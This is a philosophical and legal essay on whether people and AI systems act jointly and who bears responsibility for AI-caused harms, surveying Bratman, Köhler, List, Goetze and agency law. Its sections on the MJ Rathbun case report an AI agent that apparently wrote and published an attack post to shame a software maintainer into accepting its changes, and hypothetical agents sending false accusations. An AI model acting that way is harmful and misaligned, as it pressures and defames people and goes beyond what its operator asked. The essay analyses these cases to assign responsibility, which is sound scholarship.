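2. Each intends that they go because of both of these intentions, and by way of plans that mesh, meaning that it is possible to carry out both people's plans.
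3. All of this is common knowledge between them. Each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, uses counterexamples to show why the first condition is not enough. Two people might each say "we are going for a walk" in the mafia sense, planning to drag the other along by force. Both intend the walk, but neither intends the other's wishes to play any part. Or I might be glad that you want to come to New York but still plan to trick you onto the train when you mean to drive. Our plans don't mesh, and I don't intend to make them mesh.

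In Bratman's account, each person is also at least slightly disposed to help the other, and each would drop their intention if the other dropped theirs. They also respond to each other's plans and actions in ways that keep the joint activity on course.

These conditions require more than successful coordination. Suppose a stranger keeps pace with you down Fifth Avenue. You each know where the other is heading, and you avoid bumping into each other. He may still not intend that the two of you walk down the street, and might gladly get in your way if he could. For Bratman, a person who intends something looks for means to achieve it, rules out conflicting options and tends not to give up the intention. Merely expecting something to happen doesn't have these effects.

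Nyholm and Köhler both assume a functionalist view of the mind, on which a state counts as an intention if it plays the right causal role, whatever it is made of. Köhler grants that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, represents the board and has the aim of winning. To act together with a person, though, an AI system would also need an intention about their joint activity, including the person's part in it.

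#### Gilbert: joint commitments

Margaret Gilbert thinks people who act together have obligations to each other. In her example, Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, which suggests to Gilbert that he had an obligation to her. The obligation comes from a joint commitment, which begins when each openly expresses readiness for it and ends only when both agree. Gilbert believes such obligations are not moral and can hold even between partners in crime.

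On Gilbert's account, an AI system could take part in a joint action only if it could have obligations to others. Köhler argues that only beings with the capacities of moral agents can have such obligations, so the account excludes current AI systems from joint action. The account also doesn't fit how people use these systems. If Nora and her software were jointly committed to complaining about the table, she would need its consent to give up, but in practice she just closes the program.

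Bratman doubts that acting together requires obligations between the participants. Two admirers of Ayn Rand could each announce "no obligations" and still sing a duet together. On his account, an AI system might therefore be a partner even if it cannot owe anyone anything.

#### Searle: intentions of the form "we"

Searle holds that someone who acts with others has a we-intention, an attitude that we cannot break down into ordinary intentions. It exists in one person's head and does not require a partner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who thinks they are helping you push your stalled car. They can have the intention "we are pushing the car" even if you are only stretching your calves before a run, or if they are hallucinating and you are not there.

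Nora can sincerely think "we are writing this letter" while she works with her software, but to act together with her, the software would need a we-intention of its own. Searle considers we-intentions a biological phenomenon, which rules this out. Köhler points out that dropping the biological requirement would not help Nyholm much, since if we cannot explain an attitude in simpler terms, we cannot test whether a machine has it.

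### Köhler's reply: supervision is not enough

Köhler uses Bratman's account to examine the Driver case because it gives Nyholm his best chance. We can describe the car as intending to drive to an address and the passenger as intending to use the car to get home. Neither intends that *they* drive home, but the car still does everything anybody wants from it and the passenger supervises it. Supervised agency can therefore exist without even the first of Bratman's conditions, so the second step of Nyholm's argument fails.

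One might object that Bratman was describing equals. He explicitly excludes cases where one party has authority over the other, such as an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip with a teacher, and all of Nyholm's examples are of that kind. Köhler answers with Scott Shapiro's suggested extension of Bratman's theory. In a hierarchical group, the person in charge intends that the subordinate adopt the orders as part of their own plans and change any plans that conflict. The subordinate intends to do so, and both intentions are common knowledge. This changes how the two sets of plans come to mesh, but the parties still need a shared intention to begin with, and a car can follow instructions without one. Shapiro prefers a weaker requirement, that the participants accept a shared plan. According to Köhler, we can read Driver so that the car does not meet that requirement either.

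Köhler has shown that supervision does not guarantee joint action. This leaves open whether supervised machines ever act jointly with people, and he says in a footnote that an AI system might satisfy Bratman's conditions if it had the right functional architecture. Nyholm could also reply that Bratman is looking for *sufficient* conditions and allows that shared intention may take more than one form. A pair that fails Bratman's test might therefore still be acting together, as perhaps an adult and a small child do when they garden. But Nyholm would then need to say what else makes it joint action, and so far he has offered only the adult's initiative and supervision, both of which a shepherd also provides to a sheepdog.

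#### Dogs, dealers and handlers

Köhler's own proposal starts from working animals. People have long used dogs to find drugs and horses to travel, and we already have norms for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong. Someone who trains and sells police dogs must prepare them properly for the job, make sure a handler can control them and warn buyers about the risks. Handlers must know those risks, protect bystanders and avoid treating a dog in ways that make it more dangerous. Anyone who breaks these norms is responsible if the dog then hurts somebody.

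Norms similar to those for animals apply to people who build or use AI systems, and Köhler thinks they should be stricter because people have more control over software than over animals. The passenger in Driver is a user and the manufacturer in Company is a maker, so he reaches the same verdicts as Nyholm without treating people and AI systems as collaborators. He even suggests that the adult bank robber uses the child as an instrument, although the child's interests and independent goals complicate that case.

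On this view, whether the instrument is an agent makes no difference to responsibility. Köhler compares using a dog with using a machine that works at random, each with a five per cent chance of injuring a bystander. Neither choice seems better or worse than the other. He treats unpredictability the same way. A strong chess engine's unpredictable moves are harmless, but sending out an armed robot whose behaviour nobody can predict is reckless, and whoever does so is responsible for the result. If the risk was low and everyone took proper care, the harm is an accident and leaves no gap in responsibility.

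The comparison with dogs works less well for the letter that Nora's assistant proposed, because the assistant, unlike a dog, read its owner's mail and suggested a grievance. We can still say that Nora used the software's text, but it is odd to say that she used the software for her own purpose when the purpose came from the software. Nyholm's account also fits this letter poorly. He calls the car's agency collaborative because somebody else chose its goal, but here the software came up with the goal, as the child does when it plays with its toys. We do not need either theory to hold Nora responsible for this letter, because she read it, copied it out and posted it herself.

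### MJ Rathbun at three moments

A long interaction may be joint action at one point and something else later, so Yao (2026) classifies the stages of an incident separately. *Acting with AI*, which draws on Bratman to sort out legal liability, divides the MJ Rathbun case into the delegation, the writing and the publication. The operator's reaction afterwards should also be a stage, because by then the operator knew what had happened.

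#### The assignment

The operator set the agent the goal of finding and fixing bugs in scientific software, kept the power to shut it down and planned to follow its work through its blog. This fits Nyholm's description of a collaboration but not Bratman's, more because of the operator than the software. The Decoder reports that the operator was testing whether an agent could manage without human intervention. Someone running that experiment intends the agent to work alone, and would spoil the result by joining in. The operator also told the agent to answer comments itself without asking, which was a refusal to coordinate plans.

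For Köhler, the assignment raises the same questions as the use of any risky instrument, namely whether the operator understood what the software might do to other people and whether they limited its reach accordingly.

#### The writing of the post

Shambaugh thinks the agent most likely wrote and published the attack without being told to. If so, there was no shared intention to attack him under any of the accounts above. Yao sees a shift here towards "autonomous drift", in which a system changes its intermediate goals without checking with the user.

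Nyholm could reply that the joint action was the whole project of contributing code, and that the attack was part of it. If the child in the bank shot a cashier, we would not excuse the adult just because nobody had planned the shooting. The reply has some force, since Shambaugh describes the post as an attempt to shame him into accepting the agent's changes. So the attack was a means, however bad, to the end the operator had chosen.

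However, the operator may not have been supervising the agent. Nyholm describes a supervisor as someone who watches what the agent is doing and can stop it or take over. By the operator's own account, they had the power to stop the agent but were not watching it. On a strict reading, then, the agent was unsupervised when it wrote the post, and Nyholm's argument does not cover the moment where we most need it. He could require less attention, since he also counts commanders as supervisors when they would stop using a military robot that failed to serve their goals. But then the operator was collaborating on a post they did not know existed, which is far from what "collaborating" usually means.

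Köhler's view handles this better. We can blame an owner for leaving a dangerous dog unattended without claiming that the owner and the dog acted together when it bit someone. Similarly, how much blame the operator deserves depends on how much risk they could have foreseen. If the operator secretly ordered the post, they are fully responsible on both views.

#### The operator's rebuke

When the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to act more professionally. This resembles the rebuke that, on Gilbert's account, partners are entitled to give each other, but it would be one only if the agent had owed the operator better behaviour. People also scold dogs and printers, which owe them nothing. The message may have been just a new instruction phrased as a reprimand.

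The rebuke matters more as evidence of what the operator knew. On Nyholm's account, it is the clearest instance of supervision in the case, because the operator had the facts and the authority but did little with either. On Köhler's account, the operator had learned that their instrument was harming someone and kept using it.

### Do newer AI agents come closer to acting together?

The cars that Nyholm and Köhler discussed drove to a destination they were given. Current AI agents break a broad goal into steps, work towards it for hours, ask questions and change course after feedback. They seem closer to meeting several of Bratman's conditions. For example, a programming agent might ask its user to approve a change, wait for her answer and revise the remaining steps if she says no. Its plan allows for her decisions, and it adjusts that plan to fit hers.

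Yao accepts the resemblance but calls it a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Yao argues that adjusting to feedback mimics mutual responsiveness, splitting a goal into steps mimics interlocking plans, and remembering the conversation mimics commitment, but denies that current systems form we-intentions or take part in genuine common knowledge. The warning is useful because people who believe they have a competent partner tend to check its work less. But the denial is weakly supported, since Yao backs it with a reference to a 2004 paper, written long before such systems existed. A functionalist will also ask how mimicking an intention differs from having one if the state plays the same role. Showing that there is an illusion would require identifying where the state fails to play that role.

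The philosopher David Velleman asked how I can intend what we do when your part is not up to me. Bratman answers that I can if I can reasonably predict that you will do your part, much as I can intend to sunbathe this afternoon if I can predict sunshine. An AI agent with a broad assignment may meet this condition less well than a self-driving car. A passenger can usually predict that the car will head for the address, while MJ Rathbun's operator could not have said what the agent would do the next day.

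An experiment from November 2026 shows why good coordination is weak evidence of shared intention. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that AI agents were given a place to store notes, described as a convenience for the agent itself, and were never told that anyone else existed. When the list of notes included an entry by another agent, the agents read such an entry in 213 of 215 runs, and in 280 of 286 runs of a second implementation. They succeeded at the joint task only through these shared notes. An ordinary workflow instruction also made a large difference. Without it, three quarters of the agents running on one model, GPT-6 Astra, never wrote down their own intermediate result after finding the store empty.

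The researchers conclude that their measure does not show that the agents intended to coordinate. The agents did not even know about each other, as Bratman's two walkers on Fifth Avenue do. This experiment involved only software, but the same caution applies when a person and an AI agent work smoothly together, because their success could come from a well-designed interface.

Bratman's conditions may be too strict. Butterfill (2016), in *Planning for Collective Agency*, contrasts Bratman's interconnected planning, in which we make plans about each other's plans, with parallel planning, in which each of us individually plans all of our actions, including the other's. An AI agent that works out an entire task, including the steps its user will have to take, does something similar. If parallel planning can be enough for acting together, software is closer to meeting the requirements than Bratman's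 conditions imply.

On Bratman's account, the person must also meet the conditions for joint action, and often does not. Nora wants a letter, and would switch to another program without regret if hers stopped working. She does not intend the complaint to succeed *by way of* the software's intentions, and probably does not care whether it has any. Her use of the software would not be joint action even if the AI system were much more capable. Other users do treat the software as a partner, and they could meet the conditions that apply to the person even if the software met none of its own.

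Some recent writers reject the choice between partner and instrument. Noller (2025) argues that language models are neither, and treats them as constituents of extended human sense-making. Strasser (2023) proposes an "AI-stance" for interactions that go beyond tool use, which doesn't require crediting the machine with full moral agency. An intermediate category may well describe Nora's months of writing as Ruth Calder better than "partner" or "instrument" does. To settle who answers for the accusation, we would also have to say which norms of responsibility go with that category.

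Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, object to calling AI systems collaborators or co-workers. They argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, whereas these systems are commercial products that somebody designed. They suggest that human dignity and transparency may require us to distinguish real peers from false ones. Their objection applies less to Nyholm than it first appears, since the collaborations he describes are openly unequal, but it does apply to his use of the word "collaboration".

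### What turns on the dispute

The two views differ when everyone has been careful. Suppose the passenger in Driver is paying attention, the manufacturer has tested the car thoroughly, and it still hits a cyclist because of a very rare fault. Köhler can call this an accident for which nobody is to blame. Nyholm writes that there should be no real doubt that the key humans bear responsibility, and that the hard question is which of them bears the most. He could allow for blameless accidents, since people who act together have them too, but on his account we look for a responsible person, while on Köhler's we first ask whether anyone failed to do what they should have.

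The two answers also give the victim different complaints. If Nora and her AI agent wrote the delegated letter together, the false accusation is part of something she did, and the driver can ask her, as a participant, to justify it. If she used an instrument, her fault is that she let software send accusations she had not read. The second complaint is easier to prove because it does not depend on what the software intended, if anything. It also describes Nora's fault more accurately. Köhler's account is therefore better for an unread letter or blog post.

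Both philosophers deny that current AI systems can be responsible, so neither allows the software a share of the blame, though calling it a partner may tempt people to give it one. Meeting Bratman's conditions would not make a system responsible, because they concern intentions, plans and knowledge, and a system might satisfy them all without being able to understand blame or respond to it. The person would then be working with a real partner but could still be the only one to blame, like the adult in the bank. Gilbert's account leaves less room for this, since on her view a partner must already be able to owe something to others. Köhler's instrument view covers only systems that are not moral agents. If an AI system became a moral agent, he says, we should think about responsibility for its actions as we do for those of an ordinary adult.

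## Can the pair itself be responsible, and can blame fall on nobody?

Nyholm and Köhler disagree about whether people act together with machines, but both hold only the people responsible. Some writers think we should instead consider whether the combination is responsible. If Nora and her software wrote the Ruth Calder letters between them, perhaps the two are responsible as a unit, as a company can be responsible for something none of its employees did alone.

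### The case for one responsible unit

*Beyond the skin bag* (Hanson 2009) is an early defence of the view that the pair itself can be responsible. If responsibility for an act belongs to whoever or whatever carried it out, our view of who is responsible depends on our view of who acted. Individualists assume that the actor is a human being. Hanson thinks that many acts are carried out by "extended agencies", which consist of people and the things they use, and that responsibility for these acts belongs jointly to the whole combination. Software that shapes what the person does is part of this combination even if it isn't a full moral agent.

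Hanson can say this because he treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility. Most philosophers distinguish the two. If shaping the result were enough for moral responsibility, the old online review that Nora's AI agent found would be partly responsible for the accusation against the driver.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* sets stricter conditions. A person and an AI system form a collective agent only if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable, meaning that it lasts and they can recover from errors. These criteria might still include too much. A scholar writing a paper may depend heavily on a search engine, but it would be absurd to call its servers part of her mind. A component therefore counts as part of the agent only if the system could not process information as it does without that component. The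 human's and the machine's processes must also continually feed into each other.

Nora's months of writing as Ruth come closest to this, because she and the software each kept building on what the other had written. The software that only polished her letter would not qualify.

Even if the pair is a collective agent, it may not be a responsible one, and the article leaves open how to distribute responsibility within such systems. In one of its examples, the members of a hiring committee use software trained on biased records, stop questioning the software's rankings, and discriminate more than they would have without it. The article treats this bias as a property of the whole system and recommends redesigning how people and software interact. This is sensible advice for fixing the system, but a rejected applicant who wants an explanation will still have to ask the committee.

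List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with corporations to get from agency to responsibility. A company can have beliefs, goals and the ability to act on them, and economists routinely explain its behaviour in those terms. Holding only its members responsible sometimes leaves part of the responsibility unassigned. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people, an inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but no individual was legally responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. Many theorists of group agency would hold the company itself responsible as well.

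List thinks we might one day hold AI systems responsible, as we do companies. To be fit for responsibility, an entity must be able to judge right and wrong and respond to those judgments, have the information it needs to do so, and control its choices. Ethics committees and compliance departments can help companies meet the first condition, because outsiders can then challenge a decision and get a reasoned answer. List sees no reason why electronic hardware should prevent an AI system from meeting all three, though he does not claim that any has.

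List compares companies with AI systems that act on their own. *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, considers groups that contain both people and AI. The comparison helps more with large organisations than with Nora. A bank that uses AI to approve loans has rules, records, money for compensation and staff who answer complaints. Nora and her software have none of these beyond what Nora herself has. List also says that acting together does not by itself create a group agent, since workers on strike remain separate agents. We should believe in a group agent only if we need one to explain what happened, and we can explain Ruth's letters by describing what Nora did, what the software did and how each influenced the other.

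### Three arguments for sharing responsibility with machines

Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, deny that a person and a machine can form a responsible hybrid agent. They argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. They also identify three forms of argument for sharing responsibility between people and machines, and consider all three invalid, meaning that the conclusion would not follow even if the premises were true.

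#### From gradual properties

Autonomy, self-control and sensitivity to reasons come in degrees, and an AI system may have some of each. It seems to follow that the system bears some responsibility, and that a more capable system bears more.

But a property can come in degrees without producing its effects in degrees. Water at 50 degrees Celsius, for example, is not half boiling. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025), which Hakli and Mäkelä co-wrote, notes that even philosophers who consider the underlying capacities gradual generally think responsible agency begins only at a certain threshold of maturity and control. A toddler has some self-control, but we don't give her a small share of the blame for a broken vase and reduce her parents' share to match.

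A defender could reply that the threshold is low and that AI systems have already reached it, but that would be a different argument and would need evidence about what these systems can do.

#### From responsibility gaps

This argument starts from a case where an AI system helps to cause something terrible and no person is fully responsible. Somebody ought to be, so the system or the pair must bear the remaining responsibility.

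Wanting a responsible party does not mean we have found one. List makes the same objection, although he is sympathetic to AI responsibility. If a hurricane causes enormous damage and people are responsible for little of it, the hurricane does not become responsible for the rest. We would first have to show that a candidate for responsibility has the right capacities.

#### From extended agency

Christian Neuhäuser has suggested that a person and a machine can together meet the conditions for moral agency. The machine would then carry some of the responsibility as a fairly autonomous part of the whole.

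This argument has two weak points. A device may contribute to someone's thinking without being part of the agent who acts, and Telakivi and colleagues treat these as separate questions. A woman might keep half her memories in her phone, but we would need a further argument to show that she and the phone jointly signed a contract. A whole can also be responsible when some of its parts are not, as the ferry company could be responsible for the sinking even though its typewriters could not. And if the pair can respond to moral reasons only because Nora can, the pair's responsibility seems to be just Nora's.

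### Does being designed rule out responsibility?

Refuting three arguments for machine responsibility does not show that machines cannot be responsible. Engineers tend to answer doubts about machine responsibility by promising to build whatever capacity is missing. In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) therefore assume, for the sake of argument, that a robot has all the relevant capacities, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on its values. They argue that such a robot might still not be responsible, because it matters how it acquired these capacities.

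They rely on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works on philosophy twelve hours a day and enjoys almost every minute. Beth is equally talented but has decided, after years of reflection, that many other things matter more. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires brainwashers to replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann and, on reflection, fully approves of her new life. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. If he is right, autonomy depends on a person's history.

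A robot resembles Beth, except that it never had values of its own to lose. Its designers have to give it some goal, such as a reward to maximise, or it would do nothing, not even learn. The robot cannot get rid of that goal, which guides everything it learns later.

Genes and upbringing shape people too, but Hakli and Mäkelä answer that the kind of shaping is what matters. They imagine a soldier's son who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years he has a crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. The son could abandon the values he grew up with, whereas the robot cannot abandon its basic goal.

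This answer is weaker than it looks, because Hakli and Mäkelä accept that a value can be compelled even if no agent put it there. Natural selection might then compel values too, and most people cannot simply stop caring about pain or about their children. The mercenary presumably changed his life by drawing on concerns he had never chosen. Some AI agents can also change a good deal about themselves. MJ Rathbun could edit the file that described its personality, although it would have done so with dispositions that came from its training.

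In *Designing responsible agents*, Gudmunsen (2025) replies directly to Hakli and Mäkelä, arguing that designed agents can be responsible under every mainstream theory of responsibility. Philosophers of free will have long discussed "design cases", in which an agent seems to lack responsibility because somebody designed it, and have developed several responses. Gudmunsen applies these responses to AI. Each allows designed agents to be responsible but restricts how designers may make them, some much more severely than others.

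Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, rejects the parallel with companies, arguing that designing a machine is like covertly manipulating it. But he concedes that a machine might escape this objection if its designers had fixed less about it. His remaining disagreement with Gudmunsen is about how tightly designers control what an agent values, and it seems unlikely that every possible design would involve too much control. Still, Gudmunsen concludes only that somebody could build a responsible agent, which gives us no reason to think that Nora's software is one.

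Hakli and Mäkelä also argue, without relying on design, that the members of a group are ultimately responsible for its actions, because they give it its purpose and it can act only through them. They admit that this argument does not fully carry over to robots, which can act without continuous human control. But it applies rather well to the hybrid agents in *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, where the human keeps control over the system's goals. The more control the human keeps, the less reason there is to hold the pair itself responsible.

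### AI that changes how responsible a person is

Software that cannot bear responsibility may still affect how much responsibility a person bears. Telakivi and colleagues examine "AI-extenders", devices that do part of a person's thinking but do not act on their own. A taxi driver who always uses a navigation app finds her way around the city very well but would be lost without the app. The paper treats her and the app as a single extended agent rather than a team of two.

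An extender can make someone responsible in more situations. Suppose Mari has borderline personality disorder so severe that she cannot freely choose how to handle her emotions. A shirt with built-in technology helps her control her impulses. While she wears it, she is a moral agent in situations where she previously was not, and other people can reasonably expect more of her.

It is harder to say how a device changes the responsibility of someone who already had some control. Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD, sometimes manages, with enormous effort, not to attack his teammates when he becomes anxious. A smartwatch now warns him when an attack is coming and tells him how to calm down. He might deserve less praise for behaving well because it has become easier, or the same praise because he always meant well. Either way, he would have less of an excuse if he ignored the warning.

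Extenders can also reduce responsibility by undermining the user's autonomy. Ruth Calder's opinions might be an example. If the software gradually led Nora to despise removal companies without her noticing, she is a little like Beth after the brainwashing. But she could have reread the letters at any time and asked herself whether she agreed with them. The software's influence would excuse the opinions much more than it would excuse sending an accusation she had not checked.

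The delegated letter is different because the AI agent acted on its own. When a navigation app suggests a turn, by contrast, the driver still has to make it.

### Can there be nobody to blame?

If neither the software nor the pair is responsible, only the people could be, and Matthias argued that sometimes none of them is either. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* reduces his argument to two premises: responsibility requires control and prediction, and learning machines sometimes allow too little of either.

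#### Views that deny the gap

Several critics accept that people cannot predict such systems in detail but deny that this creates a responsibility gap. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue that some of the harms are blameless and that we can indirectly blame the machine's makers or regulators for the rest. The real danger, they argue, is a "control gap", in which a machine falls short of the reasons-responsive control it ought to imitate and is therefore riskier than it should be. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists several other sceptics, including Daniel Tigard, who thinks that no gap remains once we have clarified our concepts.

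*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that the responsibility gap is a mirage and that AI concentrates human responsibility instead of diluting it. On its account, software can't bear responsibility, so people bear all of it: designers for how they built the system, deployers for the setting they put it in and the pressures they put on it, and operators for checking its output.

If the software has no share of the responsibility, only people can be responsible, but it does not follow that any of them is. When lightning burns down a house, it has no share of the responsibility, but we do not conclude that the owner has all of it. The division of duties helps us find a guilty person only if somebody neglected a duty.

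#### Views that accept it

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) accepts that there is a responsibility gap because users, developers, deployers and third parties all lack complete control over what an AI agent does. But complete control is too strict a requirement, since employers and dog owners can be responsible without it. The argument also seems to show only that we cannot put the blame on a single individual, and several people might still share it.

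Leibo and colleagues describe a more worrying possibility, in which people release large numbers of AI systems that trade shares from bank accounts the systems themselves control. There is no technical obstacle to this, and the economy could fill up with activity for which no entity was responsible. In some cases, the problem would be the familiar one of finding the person who started the system. But if a system ran for years without oversight, its creator's decisions might eventually have little to do with its actions.

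Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, even welcomes some responsibility gaps, because when every option is terrible, it may be better to hand the choice to a machine than to make a person live with it. This argument may have some appeal in a hospital short of ventilators, but it doesn't apply to false accusations, because nobody is ever forced to choose between them.

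#### Telling a gap from an accident

List uses a definition from Johannes Himmelreich that makes the dispute easier to settle in particular cases. There is a responsibility gap if a merely minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who did the same thing would be responsible.

Suppose an AI agent repeats a false claim from a court record that anyone would have trusted. There is no responsibility gap, because a human assistant would have had a good excuse for doing the same. If the AI agent makes the claim up, there may well be a gap, because we would blame a human assistant who did that. List believes such gaps are possible even when everybody involved was diligent, although he doubts that unpredictability alone excuses anyone.

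*How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that AI systems can be blameworthy in one sense. It also points out that some contributors to the debate are thinking of punishment and others of answerability. After a harm, there could be nobody to punish but still somebody who owes the victim an explanation.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

In an example by Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. He will feel a kind of regret that no bystander feels, and we would think less of him if he didn't. Williams took this to show that luck plays a role in morality. Enoch (2011), in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency*, agrees that the regret is appropriate but argues that people are not responsible for consequences they could not control, though they may have a moral duty to *take* responsibility for them.

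Enoch thinks a person can become responsible by an act of will, somewhat as people can acquire an obligation by making a promise, so taking responsibility is more than admitting to something. This power has limits. People are responsible for their own actions whether they accept it or not, and nobody alive today can become responsible for Thomas Jefferson's ownership of slaves. Enoch calls the cases in between penumbral agency. They include the actions of one's country and young children, and the uncontrolled consequences of one's own acts.

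*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) applies a similar idea to AI. In its example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. Although the parents did not pour the gravy, we expect them to apologise, make sure the cousin is unharmed and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as someone at the next table might, we would think they had failed to grasp something about being a parent. Goetze believes that computing professionals have a similar connection to the systems they develop, and calls it moral entanglement. They may not be to blame for the harm these systems cause, but they have to take responsibility for it.

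Goetze thinks that four other proposals only work around the problem:

- Strict liability settles who must pay under the law, but not what we should think of that person morally.
- Attributionism does not help if a drone's developer is horrified by what the drone did.
- We could "blame" the software by retraining it, but this is more like retraining a badly raised dog.
- Professional codes can name somebody to answer for the harm, but they don't explain why it should be that person.

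Moral entanglement is meant to provide the missing explanation, but it does not obviously pick out the developer. The developer of Nora's AI agent had never heard of the driver, whereas Nora set the agent to work for her own purposes and is the one who can write to the firm. In such cases, the comparison with parents seems to fit the operator at least as well as the developer.

### A careful operator whose AI agent defames someone

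Suppose Nora has become more careful and now runs a free advice service for people who are moving house. An AI agent answers their emails. She tested it on several hundred old enquiries before letting it reply to anyone. It may use only documents she has checked, and she has told it not to comment on individuals. A filter holds back every reply that contains a person's name, and Nora reads a sample of the rest each morning.

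One night the agent mixes up two documents and tells a customer that the driver of a local firm's only van had been drinking. The reply contains no name, so the filter lets it through. Nora finds the reply in the morning, but by then the customer has posted it online and the firm has suspended the driver. Let us assume that nobody could reasonably have expected her to do more.

A human assistant who mixed up the documents would be to blame for carelessness. If the developer was equally careful, this is a responsibility gap by Himmelreich's definition. People who accept such gaps can tell the driver only that he was wronged and nobody is to blame for it.

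Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would ask whether the agent was acceptably safe. If it was, the false accusation was an accident. If not, whoever made the agent or allowed it onto the market is to blame. Köhler would similarly ask whether Nora took adequate precautions, and would also find no fault. On either view, she would be negligent to leave her filter unchanged now that she knows it misses people whom a reader can identify without a name.

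According to the view that the gap is illusory, an operator must verify what the software produces. If this means reading every message, Nora failed, and we were wrong to assume that she took all reasonable care. If it means checking as much as is reasonable, she did her duty, and we still have not found anyone to blame.

Hanson would hold Nora and the agent jointly responsible. But the agent has no money and cannot make amends, so Nora would have to provide whatever the pair owes. If joint responsibility means she owes less than she otherwise would, the driver bears the difference. If she owes as much, it is hard to see what the agent's share adds.

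List would want responsibility settled in advance. In high-stakes settings, he would permit an autonomous system only if it is fit to bear responsibility itself or a legal representative has assumed it, perhaps with insurance. An advice service may not count as high-stakes, but if it did, the driver could get compensation without showing that Nora had done anything wrong.

Enoch and Goetze offer the driver something the other views leave out. The false message is an uncontrolled consequence of Nora's decision to use the agent, so it plausibly falls within her penumbral agency. She should tell the driver that the accusation is hers to answer for, not merely that the software made a mistake. Following Goetze's example of the parents, she should also apologise, correct the claim with the customer and the firm, and try to get the driver reinstated. The developer should find out why the agent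 confused the documents. Nora and the developer can do all this without confessing to faults they did not commit.

Nora can have a duty to take responsibility for the accusation without already being responsible for it. If she refused, the driver could blame her for treating the accusation as none of her business, but still not for the accusation itself. The responsibility gap is therefore narrow, because although nobody is to blame for the accusation, somebody has a duty to explain it and to help put things right.

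It is less clear how much this duty requires of her. Correcting the claim takes an hour, and it would be outrageous not to do it. But paying the driver's wages for a year might ruin Nora, who gives her advice for free, and the idea of taking responsibility does not specify where the duty ends.

Nora must at least act in her own name. Shambaugh received apologies only from software and an anonymous operator. If Nora had the software write to the driver as Ruth Calder, he would get another polite letter but still have nobody to hold to what it said.

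## How does the law treat a person who acts through an AI system?

If the driver sues Nora over something her AI agent wrote, the judge needs a legal rule that attributes the words to her, whether or not she is willing to take responsibility. Agency law is an obvious place to look because it deals with people who act through other people.

US judges developed most of agency law case by case. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised it in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which courts widely treat as authoritative. Its rules assume that the agent is a person. Software cannot agree to anything or be sued, so some rules carry over to AI agents much better than others.

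### Agency law when the agent is software

#### Agreement and authority

Under section 1.01 of the Restatement, an agency relationship exists when one person shows that she wants another to act on her behalf and under her control, and the other agrees. If Nora hires a solicitor, she can instruct him as he works and dismiss him. She can also instruct an AI agent and switch it off, but the software never agrees to act for her, so it does not meet the definition.

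However, a company that runs the software can agree. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* describes a hypothetical literary agency, LitAI, that uses AI agents to pitch new authors' work to publishers. An author who signs up may have LitAI as her legal agent, with the software as LitAI's tool. Someone who has a coding program update her own blog has no legal agent. Nora is more like the blogger, because her AI agent wrote from her own account.

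A legal agent has actual authority to do what the principal asked for and whatever else the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant whose boss hands him an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The boss picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although the post office would have charged $75. He probably had authority to do so, because a reasonable person in his position would have thought the boss wanted speed and certainty. The boss must therefore reimburse him.

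A court can ask how a reasonable person would have read an instruction to an AI agent, even though it cannot ask what the agent believed. If Nora tells her agent to get compensation for the table, the instruction covers accepting a fair offer but not inventing an accusation. Broader instructions are harder to interpret. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, without saying which platform to use, whom to sell to or how to advertise. A human agent would sometimes have a duty to ask the user for such details.

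Apparent authority protects outsiders who cannot see the principal's private instructions. Suppose a shop owner forbids her manager to give discounts of more than 10%, and the manager sells a sofa at 20% off. The sale probably binds the owner, because she put him in charge of the shop and the customer had no reason to suspect a limit. This rule suits software rather well because it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider reasonably believed, and hardly at all on the agent's state of mind. As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, a dispute about an AI agent could therefore depend on which credentials and permissions a company gave the agent and how the company presented the agent's authority to customers.

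#### Later approval and hidden principals

A principal can also ratify an act, which means approving it after the event. If she knows the important facts and accepts the result, the law treats the act as if she had authorised it from the start. She can accept it without saying so, for example by keeping the proceeds. The Restatement applies ratification to torts as well as contracts. Ratification requires little of the agent at the time of approval, so a court could extend the rule to software fairly easily. The court would still have to decide how much silence counts as approval. That question would arise for MJ Rathbun's operator, who learned of the attack and left the agent running.

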